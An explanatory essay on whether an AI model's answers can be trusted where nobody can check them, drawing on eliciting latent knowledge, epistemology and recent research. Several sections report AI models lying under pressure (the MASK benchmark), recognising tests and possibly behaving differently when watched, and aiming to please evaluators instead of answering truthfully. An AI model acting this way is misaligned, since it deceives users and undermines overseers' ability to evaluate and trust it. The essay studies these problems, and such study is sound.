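# What an AI Model Is Trying to Do When It Answers Questions, and Whether Its Answers Can Be Trusted

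## Right answers, aims and standards of evidence

AI models that answer questions, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that take in text and produce text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, the best models match or exceed human experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to chemistry, though they still sometimes give false information. Anyone can check an answer about a sum or a capital city, but some answers can't be checked, either because no measurement exists or because the question is too hard for the person asking it. Whether it is reasonable to trust a model on those questions depends on what it is trying to do when it answers and how it weighs evidence, and its right answers to other questions don't show either of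 these.

Researchers call a technical version of this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021 as getting an AI to report what it knows, regardless of how training has shaped its internal workings. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restated it mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Philosophers have long argued over related questions about what lying is and what it takes to have a belief or an aim at all.

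### How a model learns to answer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. In a language model, the weights determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next word of a text. A training algorithm, rather than people, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's output with the correct output, and adjusts the weights so that the same mistake would be smaller next time.

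Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model over billions or trillions of examples and score it on how much probability it gave to the actual next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that a base model does not yet follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

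Pre-training favours true statements only to the extent that the training text is true. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay from the era of OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the example of a model that is asked what happens if you break a mirror and answers "seven years of bad luck". The same model might well call this a superstition if someone asked whether it was true. Both answers are likely continuations of the words before them, which is all that pre-training rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that a well-trained base model should produce some falsehoods even if all its training text were correct. This is clearest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays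 wrong.

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers still score the model on predicting the next word, but the text now consists of example instructions with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained on roughly 13,000 examples written by people; modern models are often trained on millions, some of them machine-generated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People rank alternative answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people prefer. The algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the human judgement with an automatic check of the result.

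In all of these stages, the algorithm uses the model's outputs and their scores to find small changes to the weights that would raise the score, makes those changes, and repeats. Developers never enter an aim, and the finished network has no labelled place where someone could look it up. Training therefore largely determines how the model answers the training questions, though not completely, because large models rarely reach a perfect score. But two sets of weights that give the same answers to those questions get the same score, even if they would behave differently elsewhere, so the scores give no reason to prefer one over the other.

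Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which trainers ask a model what happens if you break a mirror. They mark "seven years of bad luck" as wrong, and mark as right the reply that nothing happens and anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. They do the same for stepping on a crack. The model could fit these marks by giving the superstition reply to every question, including one about putting a fork in an electrical socket. An example about sockets would rule that out, but the model could still be following another rule, such as "give the top-voted answer on a question-and-answer website" or "say what the questioner thinks is true". More examples would rule out more of these rules, but nobody can be sure that only "tell the truth" remains.

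This can happen in practice, at least in small systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports experiments in simulated grid worlds, where programs learn to move around through rewards. A standard training method produced programs that behaved well in training but, in new environments, acted as if they were pursuing a substitute for the intended goal. Other training methods made this rarer. Grid worlds are very different from language models, so these results don't show how common the problem is in chatbots.

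Some developers write down the aims they want their models to have. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a constitution for the model, which it uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. The document affects Claude only through training, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it. The constitution is useful for learning what Anthropic hopes for, but readers still have to find out what the training produced.

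### The weather station

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that reports on the weather. The model reads a station's instruments, which measure temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions. During training it earns one point when its answer agrees with the relevant measurement and nothing otherwise. Someone may ask whether the sun shone. No instrument records sunshine, so the evaluator (the person or mechanism that marks the answers) cannot check the model's answer. The model can still make an informed guess, because sunshine affects what the instruments measure.

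Sunshine is a latent variable here, meaning a fact that the questioner cannot observe directly. A variable can be latent for some observers and not others. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and rough location from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for them until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Sharing the data does not always help. A drone may send its operator the same laser range measurements that its own software uses, but the operator sees only a cloud of points and may have a much poorer idea of what is in front of the drone. A model's answer would be most useful in cases like these, because the model may have information that the questioner cannot get any other way.

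### Objective, aim, belief and standards

Four things about the weather model are easy to confuse. One is its training objective, which is the score that training adjusts the model to improve. Here, the model scores points for agreeing with the instruments. The developers chose that score and can read it in their code.

The model's aim is what it is in fact trying to bring about. It might be trying to describe the weather, or to repeat what the dials show, or to give whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct. While the instruments work and the evaluator is competent, all of these lead to the same answers about temperature and rain. They can part when something breaks. Suppose the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" through a gale, and the model learns of the fault. A model that repeats dials will go on reporting no wind. One that is trying to describe the weather will set the gauge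 aside and estimate the wind from the other readings and from how windy the place usually is. (What it takes for a network to be "trying" at all is a harder matter, and philosophers disagree about it.)

A model's beliefs are what it takes to be true. They make up its world model, an internal representation of how things are and what causes what. Friedl and colleagues treat beliefs as a set of probabilities over a causal diagram, without assuming that the model has a mind. Beliefs and aims can vary separately. A model that aims for good marks may have the same beliefs about sunshine as one that aims for accuracy, but give a different answer.

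The remaining item is the model's epistemic standards, which are its prior and its rules for weighing evidence and deciding what to assert. A prior is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees the data. Suppose two models learn that a day was warm and dry, and both take such readings to be four times as likely on a sunny day as on a dull one. One model begins with a 30 per cent prior for sunshine, so its odds go from 3:7 to 12:7 and it ends at about 63 per cent. The other begins at 10 per cent, so its odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 and it ends at about 31 per cent. Asked for a best guess, the first model will answer that the sun shone and the second that it did not. Yet both may read the thermometer and the rain gauge without error, and so get identical scores on those readings. The problem is worse with real neural networks, because their prior is implicit in the architecture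 and training rather than set as an explicit number.

Bad rules for weighing evidence can do as much damage as a bad prior. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, though their reports are always correct. When they tell him that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and rules it offside. He wants to make the right call and has all the information he needs, but he gets it wrong because he distrusts his linesmen.

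The decision about what to assert is also separate, and the training objective visibly affects it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than silence. If an error lost one point, a guess would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) on average and would beat silence only when *p* exceeded one half. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore differ in how readily they answer, and the usual scoring favors the one that guesses when unsure.

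### Truthful and honest answers

A truthful answer is one that is true, whatever the model believes. An honest answer reports what the model itself takes to be most probable. Friedl and colleagues write this out for a variable *Y*, such as sunshine, and it simplifies as follows. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if

P(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | observations) for every possible value *y′*,

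where P stands for the model's own probabilities, which may be poor ones.

This is a modest standard. A model that gives sunshine a probability of 60 per cent, rain 20 and fog 20 is honest if it says without qualification that the sun shone. A wild guess at a birthday could also count as honest if the model gave that date the highest probability, although three different dates in three attempts hardly suggest that one date consistently ranked highest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question could be read as a request for the probabilities themselves, which would require a different definition of honesty. They chose the best guess because chatbots mostly assert things outright.

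An honest answer can be false. Another of their referees trusts his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time. Once, they wrongly tell him that a player is offside, and he rules the player offside. His call is false, although nobody in his position could have done better.

An answer can also be dishonest and still be truthful in the sense just defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, tells them that he is in the cemetery. Gris is in fact there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta meant to deceive, but an evaluator who marks answers against the facts would give him full marks. (The encyclopedia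 calls his statement "untruthful", because writers on lying often use that word for statements the speaker believes to be false.)

Tests of language models also show that a model with more accurate beliefs is not necessarily more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 30 models about some 1,500 factual matters, once under pressure to say something false (in drafting a press statement, for instance) and several times neutrally. They took the consistent neutral answer as the model's belief and counted a lie whenever the answer under pressure contradicted it. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from about 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

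The second correlation calls for some caution, because a model with no consistent belief on a matter cannot lie about it under these rules, so weaker models may have had fewer chances to lie. The method also assumes that a model says what it believes when nobody is pressuring it. That assumption is reasonable for the poverty rate of the United States, but it is in doubt for a question that no one can check. The benchmark does establish that a high accuracy score does not measure honesty. Ren and colleagues find that developers' own evaluations confuse the two.

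Suppose the weather model has answered ten thousand questions about temperature and rain without an error, and someone asks it whether the sun shone last Tuesday. Does its record justify relying on the reply? The first explanation of this record that comes to mind is that the model is trying to tell us the truth. What would have to be true of the network or its behaviour for that explanation to be correct?

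## What a record of correct answers shows

If the weather model is trying to tell us the truth about the weather, then its answers should at least depend on the weather. It would have answered differently if the day had been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick built a definition of knowledge on this kind of dependence. Nozick's *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), which abridges part of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, gives four conditions for someone to know a thing:

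1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

The fourth condition adds to the first two because it also covers circumstances slightly different from the actual ones. Nozick borrows an example in which someone kills a dictator. The newspapers report the death, then all of them falsely deny it, and their readers believe the denial. One man happens to miss the denial and still believes the dictator is dead. On Nozick's view he doesn't know this, because he would have believed the denial too if he had seen it.

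The third condition also depends on the surroundings. A driver who sees a barn from the road normally knows it is a barn. But if the region is full of papier-mâché copies, he doesn't know it even when looking at a real one, because he would have believed the same of a copy. Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when it meets both of the last two conditions.

We can apply the conditions to a model's answers instead of its beliefs, since philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs. On a warm day, the weather model's answer is "warm". If the day had been cold, the thermometer would have shown a low reading and the answer would have been "cold". The model's answer therefore tracks the temperature, at least at this station. The same network might not track it at a station where thermometers often stick.

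An evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct, also tracks the temperature as long as the evaluator has a working thermometer. But it does not track sunshine if the evaluator would accept "sunny" for any warm, dry day. On a warm, dry, sunny day, the simulator says "sunny" and is right. It would have said the same if the day had been overcast but just as warm and dry.

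An honest model with only the same readings might do no better, because its best guess for a warm, dry, overcast day may also be "sunny". Failing to track a fact therefore does not prove that a model has a bad goal. The two models' answers differ when they have information that the evaluator lacks, such as the fact that a gauge has jammed.

A model can even track a compound statement without tracking one of its parts. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's book, notes that on Nozick's account someone can know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*. Nozick pointed this out himself, though many critics think it refutes his definition. Either way, models could easily produce such answers. Suppose the simulator answers that Tuesday was calm and sunny. If a light breeze would have been a smaller change in the weather than cloud cover, then the statement would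 most easily have been false because of a breeze. The wind gauge would have shown the breeze, and the simulator would have answered differently. So the whole statement passes Nozick's test, although the part about the sun fails it.

### Three hundred correct answers

Nobody can observe what a model would have said on a day that never happened. Evaluators have to work from the answers it gave on days that did. Suppose they check 300 answers and find no errors. If the model errs on a fraction *e* of such questions, and its errors are independent of each other, the probability of a perfect record is

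(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰.

This equals 0.05 when *e* is about 0.0099. A model with an error rate above 1 per cent would therefore get all 300 right less than 5 per cent of the time, and statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of answers, so the ten thousand perfect answers about temperature and rain give a bound of 0.03 per cent. (This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is below the bound. To calculate that, we would need a prior over error rates.)

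The calculation treats the 300 questions as independent. If they come in 30 batches of ten, and the model gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong, then the evaluators have only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 9.5 per cent.

It also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions we care about. Suppose that nine tenths of users' questions are checkable and the evaluators drew all 300 test questions from those. The 1 per cent bound then applies only to the checkable questions. If the model got all the others wrong, its overall error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per cent, and the test record would be the same.

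When answers can be checked but checking is expensive, evaluators can let the model answer every question, then check 300 of its answers chosen at random. The bound then applies to the whole set, including the answers they didn't check. This doesn't work for a question that nobody can check, because it has no chance of being in the sample.

### Two aims that fit the same record

The error bound concerns how often the model is wrong. To learn about its aim, we have to compare hypotheses. Let one hypothesis be that the model is trying to describe the weather and the other that it is trying to give the answers the evaluator would mark as correct. Assume that the model is competent and the evaluator made no mistakes, so that both hypotheses predict all 300 answers with certainty. By Bayes' rule,

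odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the record under the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the record under the second).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 1 ÷ 1, so the test doesn't change a person's odds, whether they began at 4:1 in favour of the truthful aim or at 1:4. Ten thousand more answers of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

The record is strong evidence of competence. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each answer right would get 300 in a row right about twice in 100 trillion attempts. Because correct answers are such strong evidence of competence, people may be tempted to treat them as evidence of good aims as well.

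Only questions on which the two hypotheses disagree can provide evidence about the model's aim. Suppose a later audit finds that the evaluator was mistaken on three of the 300 questions, and that the model gave the same three wrong answers. The simulator hypothesis predicts this with certainty. If a model trying to describe the weather had an independent one in ten chance of making each of those mistakes, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of the simulator. The person who began at 4:1 for the truthful aim should now be at 1:250. The other 297 answers don't shift these odds, and the three that do could be identified only because someone was able to check the evaluator.

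The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same record of success, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

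Goodman argued that whether the definition of a colour word needs a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it. He defined "bleen" the other way round, as blue before *t* and green after. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". He concluded that we are right to prefer "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue". This doesn't help much with a neural network, because the network may not use the categories that our words name. Which of two rules it learns depends on its implicit prior as well as on the data.

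The rival rules for a model are also less contrived than "grue". Goodman's date is arbitrary, but training does treat checkable and uncheckable questions differently, because an evaluator can mark only the checkable ones against the facts. And the rule "say what the evaluator would mark as correct" covers both kinds of question without an exception.

### Models that recognise tests

Even for checkable questions, the error bound from tests may not hold in ordinary use. A model may answer differently during a test if it can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

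In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest from each developer scored higher than that developer's older models.

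These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and Li and colleagues did not examine whether it acts differently as a result. They treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. In a comparison of six models, all six were most likely to judge conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be real use, regardless of which company made the judging model.

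Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose weights are public. In all six, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real conversations better than chance, though it may have relied partly on differences in subject and style. Yet when the models responded to 1,000 test prompts, at least 94 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test. Such signs were hardly more common for the prompts that looked most test-like internally. A model's not mentioning a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

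This makes it hard to interpret the published rates at which models mention that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9 per cent of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such mentions in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The drop could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, or that it mentioned them less often. Apollo's *Scheming research* page reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had observed so far.

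A model's awareness of being tested matters most when the test is of its aims. In his forum posts, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo said it could not properly assess whether the model's aims were the intended ones, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* describes how OpenAI and Apollo trained models against covert misbehaviour, which reduced that behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

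None of this shows that chatbots get more sums wrong when they think the user is real. But we can work out how much it would weaken a record of correct answers if they did. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of test questions and answers those more carefully. Of 300 correct answers, only about 60 are then evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the model's error rate in ordinary use is about 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent. If the model recognised every test question, the record would set no upper bound on that rate.

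### Reliance without insight

So far, the case for relying on a model has rested on its error rate, not on understanding how it works. Some philosophers think this is enough. Reliabilism is the view that a reliable process justifies the beliefs it produces. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted it to computer simulations as "computational reliabilism". A simulation runs through more steps than anyone could inspect, so nobody can justify its results by checking each step. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers may believe the results anyway if the simulation tends to give true ones. In an example they borrow, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky good cup from a bad machine does.

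Durán and Formanek ask the believer for reasons to think the process is reliable, whereas traditional reliabilists don't require the believer to know that it is. These reasons can come from four sources. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements, see whether differently built models give the same result, look at the history of successes and failures, and consult experts.

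Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and argues that reliability is more than a track record. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", which it did with about 95 per cent accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that its output still gave no reason to believe that a person was a criminal, because facial features alone can't justify that conclusion. He thinks we also need evidence from outside the program, including sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts.

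In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that chatbots are mostly accurate but denies that simply trusting them gives us knowledge. He distinguishes relying on people from trusting them. You might rely on a careless tax adviser because his boss audits his work, without trusting him. To trust someone as a source of information, you need them to be telling you what they believe. Pritchard uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe what she taught.

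The teacher is a good analogy for an evaluation simulator. Her lessons are accurate because the syllabus is accurate. If a pupil asks about something the syllabus doesn't cover, we can't tell from her record in class whether she will answer from the science or from her own beliefs. The tax adviser presents the same problem. The audit is a good reason to rely on him, but only for the work his boss checks.

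Pritchard thinks a chatbot understands and believes nothing, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar, so he would not compare it to the teacher. He argues against relying on it even as we rely on a thermometer, because it is unsafe, meaning that it could easily go wrong. A parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time is still unsafe if a flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump. He argues that chatbots are unsafe in this way because they are indifferent to the truth. They invent facts and sources, and usually withdraw them at once when a user objects.

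The claim that models are indifferent to truth is weaker than it looks. A model that ranks answers by what users will accept might withdraw an error when challenged, but so might a model that had made an honest mistake. Invented facts don't prove indifference either, because Kalai and colleagues' scoring argument explains why a model would guess when unsure, whatever its aim. And if a model made no errors in ten thousand well-chosen questions of one kind, it is hard to see how its answers to further questions of that kind could "easily" be wrong. Pritchard does allow that people can gain knowledge from chatbots when they have independent support for the answers, which is a sensible approach to questions that can be checked.

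Other philosophers are more willing to treat AI as an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert, and that it may be partly a scientific instrument and partly an expert. Ted Mark, in a conference abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), suggests that we read a model's output as a report of what some speaker would say. On his view, we are justified in believing the output only if, among other things, that speaker is an authority on the subject. If the speaker is in effect the evaluator, this supports relying on the model for temperature but not for sunshine, where the evaluator is guessing. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe language models as increasingly able to pursue goals of their own in gathering and sharing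 knowledge. If they are right, comparing a model to a thermometer is misleading, because a thermometer has no goals that could change its readings when nobody can check them.

### Reliabilism for checkable and uncheckable questions

For checkable questions, the reliabilists have the stronger argument. If evaluators draw the test questions fairly and the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, a long record of correct answers justifies relying on the model, whatever its aim. For these questions, an evaluation simulator with a competent evaluator is as useful as an honest model. The user doesn't need to have run the tests. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, treats justification as something that groups share, and on that approach users can rely on checks that others carried out.

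Durán and Formanek state that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. To apply this argument to uncheckable questions, we would already have to know what the model is trying to do, because its aim determines which situations are similar. A question about sunshine may be similar to one about temperature if the model is trying to describe the weather, but for an evaluation simulator they differ in the one respect that matters: whether the evaluator can see the answer.

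Scientists rely on simulations of things they can't measure, but they write the equations themselves, often from well-tested theory, and can check that the program solves them. A reliabilist might point out that nobody asks what a climate model is aiming at, but a language model differs because nobody writes down the rule it follows when it answers a question. Its answers can't be compared with measurements where none exist, and its history of success comes from questions that people can check. Experts can reject a wildly implausible answer, but this doesn't help when the model's answers may draw on more knowledge than the experts have. Of Durán and Formanek's four sources, comparison between models applies best here, because it doesn't require knowing the true answer.

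### Checks for consistency

The simplest such comparison is between a single model's own answers. If the weather model answers in one conversation that the sun shone all Tuesday afternoon, and in another that thick cloud covered the station from noon until dusk, we know that at least one answer is false, even without a record of the sunshine. If evaluators ask it 300 pairs of questions, with no question used twice, and the two answers contradict each other in 12 pairs, at least 12 of the 600 answers are wrong.

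An answer that nobody can check directly may also have consequences that someone can check. If the sun shone all afternoon, the solar panels on a nearby roof should have produced plenty of electricity, and the owner's meter will show how much. This evidence is indirect, because panels also produce some power under light cloud, but the evaluator didn't use it in training. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a simulator of that evaluator to give answers that agree with the meter.

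Comparing several models can also help if they are different enough. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and their contacts, and the other of whole populations and the travel between them. When models this different produce the same result, it is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them. Durán and Formanek say that to get the necessary variety, researchers must change a model's structure, not just its parameters. Language models trained on similar text and human ratings may therefore give the same answer because they share a mistake.

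The main weakness of all these checks is that false answers can be consistent. If an evaluator has wrong but coherent beliefs about the weather, a good simulation of that evaluator will never contradict itself, and several models trained to satisfy the same evaluator will agree with one another. Rewarding consistency during training weakens the checks further, because a model can then earn the reward by making its false answers consistent.

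## What it means for a model to be trying to do something

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this intent alignment. The claim that a model is trying to tell us the truth is likewise a claim about its motives.

Christiano separates motives from knowledge and ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If it chose apples because it thought the person liked them, Christiano would call it aligned, since it was trying to do what the person wanted. Teaching it more about the person's tastes would make it more useful but no more aligned. Similarly, a weather model that reports sunshine on a cloudy day may still be trying to tell the truth.

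It isn't always clear what counts as a mistake, though. Suppose the weather model reports "no wind" whenever the gauge jams. It would give that answer if it were trying to repeat the dials, but also if it were trying to describe the weather and wrongly believed that gauges never jam.

Christiano conceded that his definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to apply them, which lead to different conclusions about what a model is trying to do if it answers every checkable question correctly and has no stated objective.

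### The training objective

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to equate a model's aim with whatever its developers trained it to do, though this is the simplest proposal. His counterexample is that natural selection favoured reproductive fitness in our ancestors, but people are not motivated to maximise it, and many use contraception.

The proposal also doesn't explain the model's answers to questions we can't check, which are the answers we most need to understand. Because no instrument measures sunshine, the weather model would have earned no points in training for either "sunny" or "overcast". If it aimed only to earn points, it would have no reason to prefer either answer. It still gives one, so something else about the network must determine which.

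With chatbots, it is also unclear which objective is the model's aim, because developers train them on several in turn. Pre-training and post-training, for example, can favour different replies to the question about broken mirrors.

Knowing the training objective narrows down what a model might be trying to do. A network trained only to report the weather is unlikely to be trying to win at chess, but many other aims are still possible.

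### Interpretationism

Someone playing chess against a computer can often predict its next move without knowing anything about its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Interpretationists think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict and explain its behaviour as rational. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) attributes a version of this view to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we are justified in ascribing mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

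*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. We therefore have to ascribe both at once. The jammed gauge allows two descriptions because if we change the belief we ascribe to the model, we can change the desire to match.

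An interpretationist would say that the weather model is trying to describe the weather, because that assumption predicts its answers. But assuming that it is trying to give the answer the evaluator would mark as correct predicts them just as well. The two aims can still differ, because interpretationists treat an aim as a disposition, which includes what the model would do in situations that haven't arisen. If the model would report the gale even when it knew that the gauge had jammed and the evaluator didn't, that would count in favour of the truthful aim, even if no gauge ever jams. If the two aims would lead to the same answers in every possible situation, an interpretationist would conclude that there is no difference between them.

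We usually recognise that someone is trying to do something when an obstacle gets in their way. For example, a person who is trying to catch a train takes a taxi when the bus doesn't come. A chatbot that answers from memory in a single reply meets no obstacles, so its behaviour gives little evidence of what it is trying to do. Goldstein and Levinstein find more to interpret in coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code editors. These agents split a task into parts, write a plan, run tests, and change the code when a test fails. It seems natural to describe this behaviour in terms of what the agent wants and believes.

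Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. They take results like this as a sign that models can use game theory to deal with other players. The evidence is fairly weak, because a model that merely reacts to earlier parts of the conversation might also change its offer.

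Even for coding agents, Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. The user's instructions supply the goal, and each session begins with no memory of the previous one. The agent's behaviour also depends on pre-training, fine-tuning, and the developer's and user's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them, so it may have competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and others have noted that a slight change in a question's wording can lead to very different behaviour. If a model gives different answers to "Did the sun shine?" and "Was it sunny?", it is hard to see both as attempts to tell the truth.

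### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the amount by which assuming a particular goal improves our predictions of a system's behaviour over random guessing. They describe the goal by a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each outcome. For a question with *n* possible answers, their formula reduces to

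score = max over *β* of the average of [log *q*(answer) − log(1/*n*)],

where the prediction *q* for each answer *a* is

*q*(*a*) = exp(*β* × *U*(*a*)) ÷ (the sum of exp(*β* × *U*(*a′*)) over all possible answers *a′*).

The average runs over the system's actual answers. The number *β* measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. When *β* is zero, *q* is a random guess, and as *β* grows large, *q* puts almost all the probability on the answers with the highest utility. We choose the *β* that best predicts the system's real behaviour, so a system can score above zero even if it often fails. "Maximum entropy" means that *q* is the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so we assume as little as possible about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

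MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes left or right to find some cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. These scores use natural logarithms, and in base 2 they are 1 bit and 0.28 bits.

Now suppose that a model answers questions with four options and gets 97 per cent right, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Let the goal be to give the true answer, with a utility of 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. The best prediction puts 97 per cent on the true answer and 1 per cent on each of the others (*β* is then about 4.6). A random guess puts 25 per cent on each. The score per question is therefore

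0.97 × log₂(0.97 ÷ 0.25) + 0.03 × log₂(0.01 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.76 bits,

out of a possible 2.

The goal of giving the answer that the evaluator will mark as correct also scores 1.76 bits. As long as the evaluator marks the true answer as correct on every question, the two goals have the same utility function, so they will score the same however many questions we add. But suppose we find out that the evaluator made mistakes, and that the model gave the answer the evaluator would accept on every question, including the ones the model got wrong. Then the evaluator goal would score the full 2 bits, and the truthful goal would stay at 1.76.

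For a model that answers questions, the score for the goal of answering truthfully is mostly accuracy on a different scale, except that consistent failure also counts as goal-directed. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always gave the false answer would score 1 bit for the goal of giving the true one, the same as a model that was always right. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable because neither record is likely to be an accident. They suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

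The goal with the highest score isn't always the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on simulated agents that had to reach a target area on a 4-by-10 grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target, an agent with the best possible strategy scored lower for reaching it, because hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of what the agent was aiming for. But when they used an algorithm to search for the goal that best fitted the same behaviour, that goal's score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its path better. Similarly, a chatbot that always puts true answers in the words of a certain textbook could score higher for imitating the textbook than for telling the truth.

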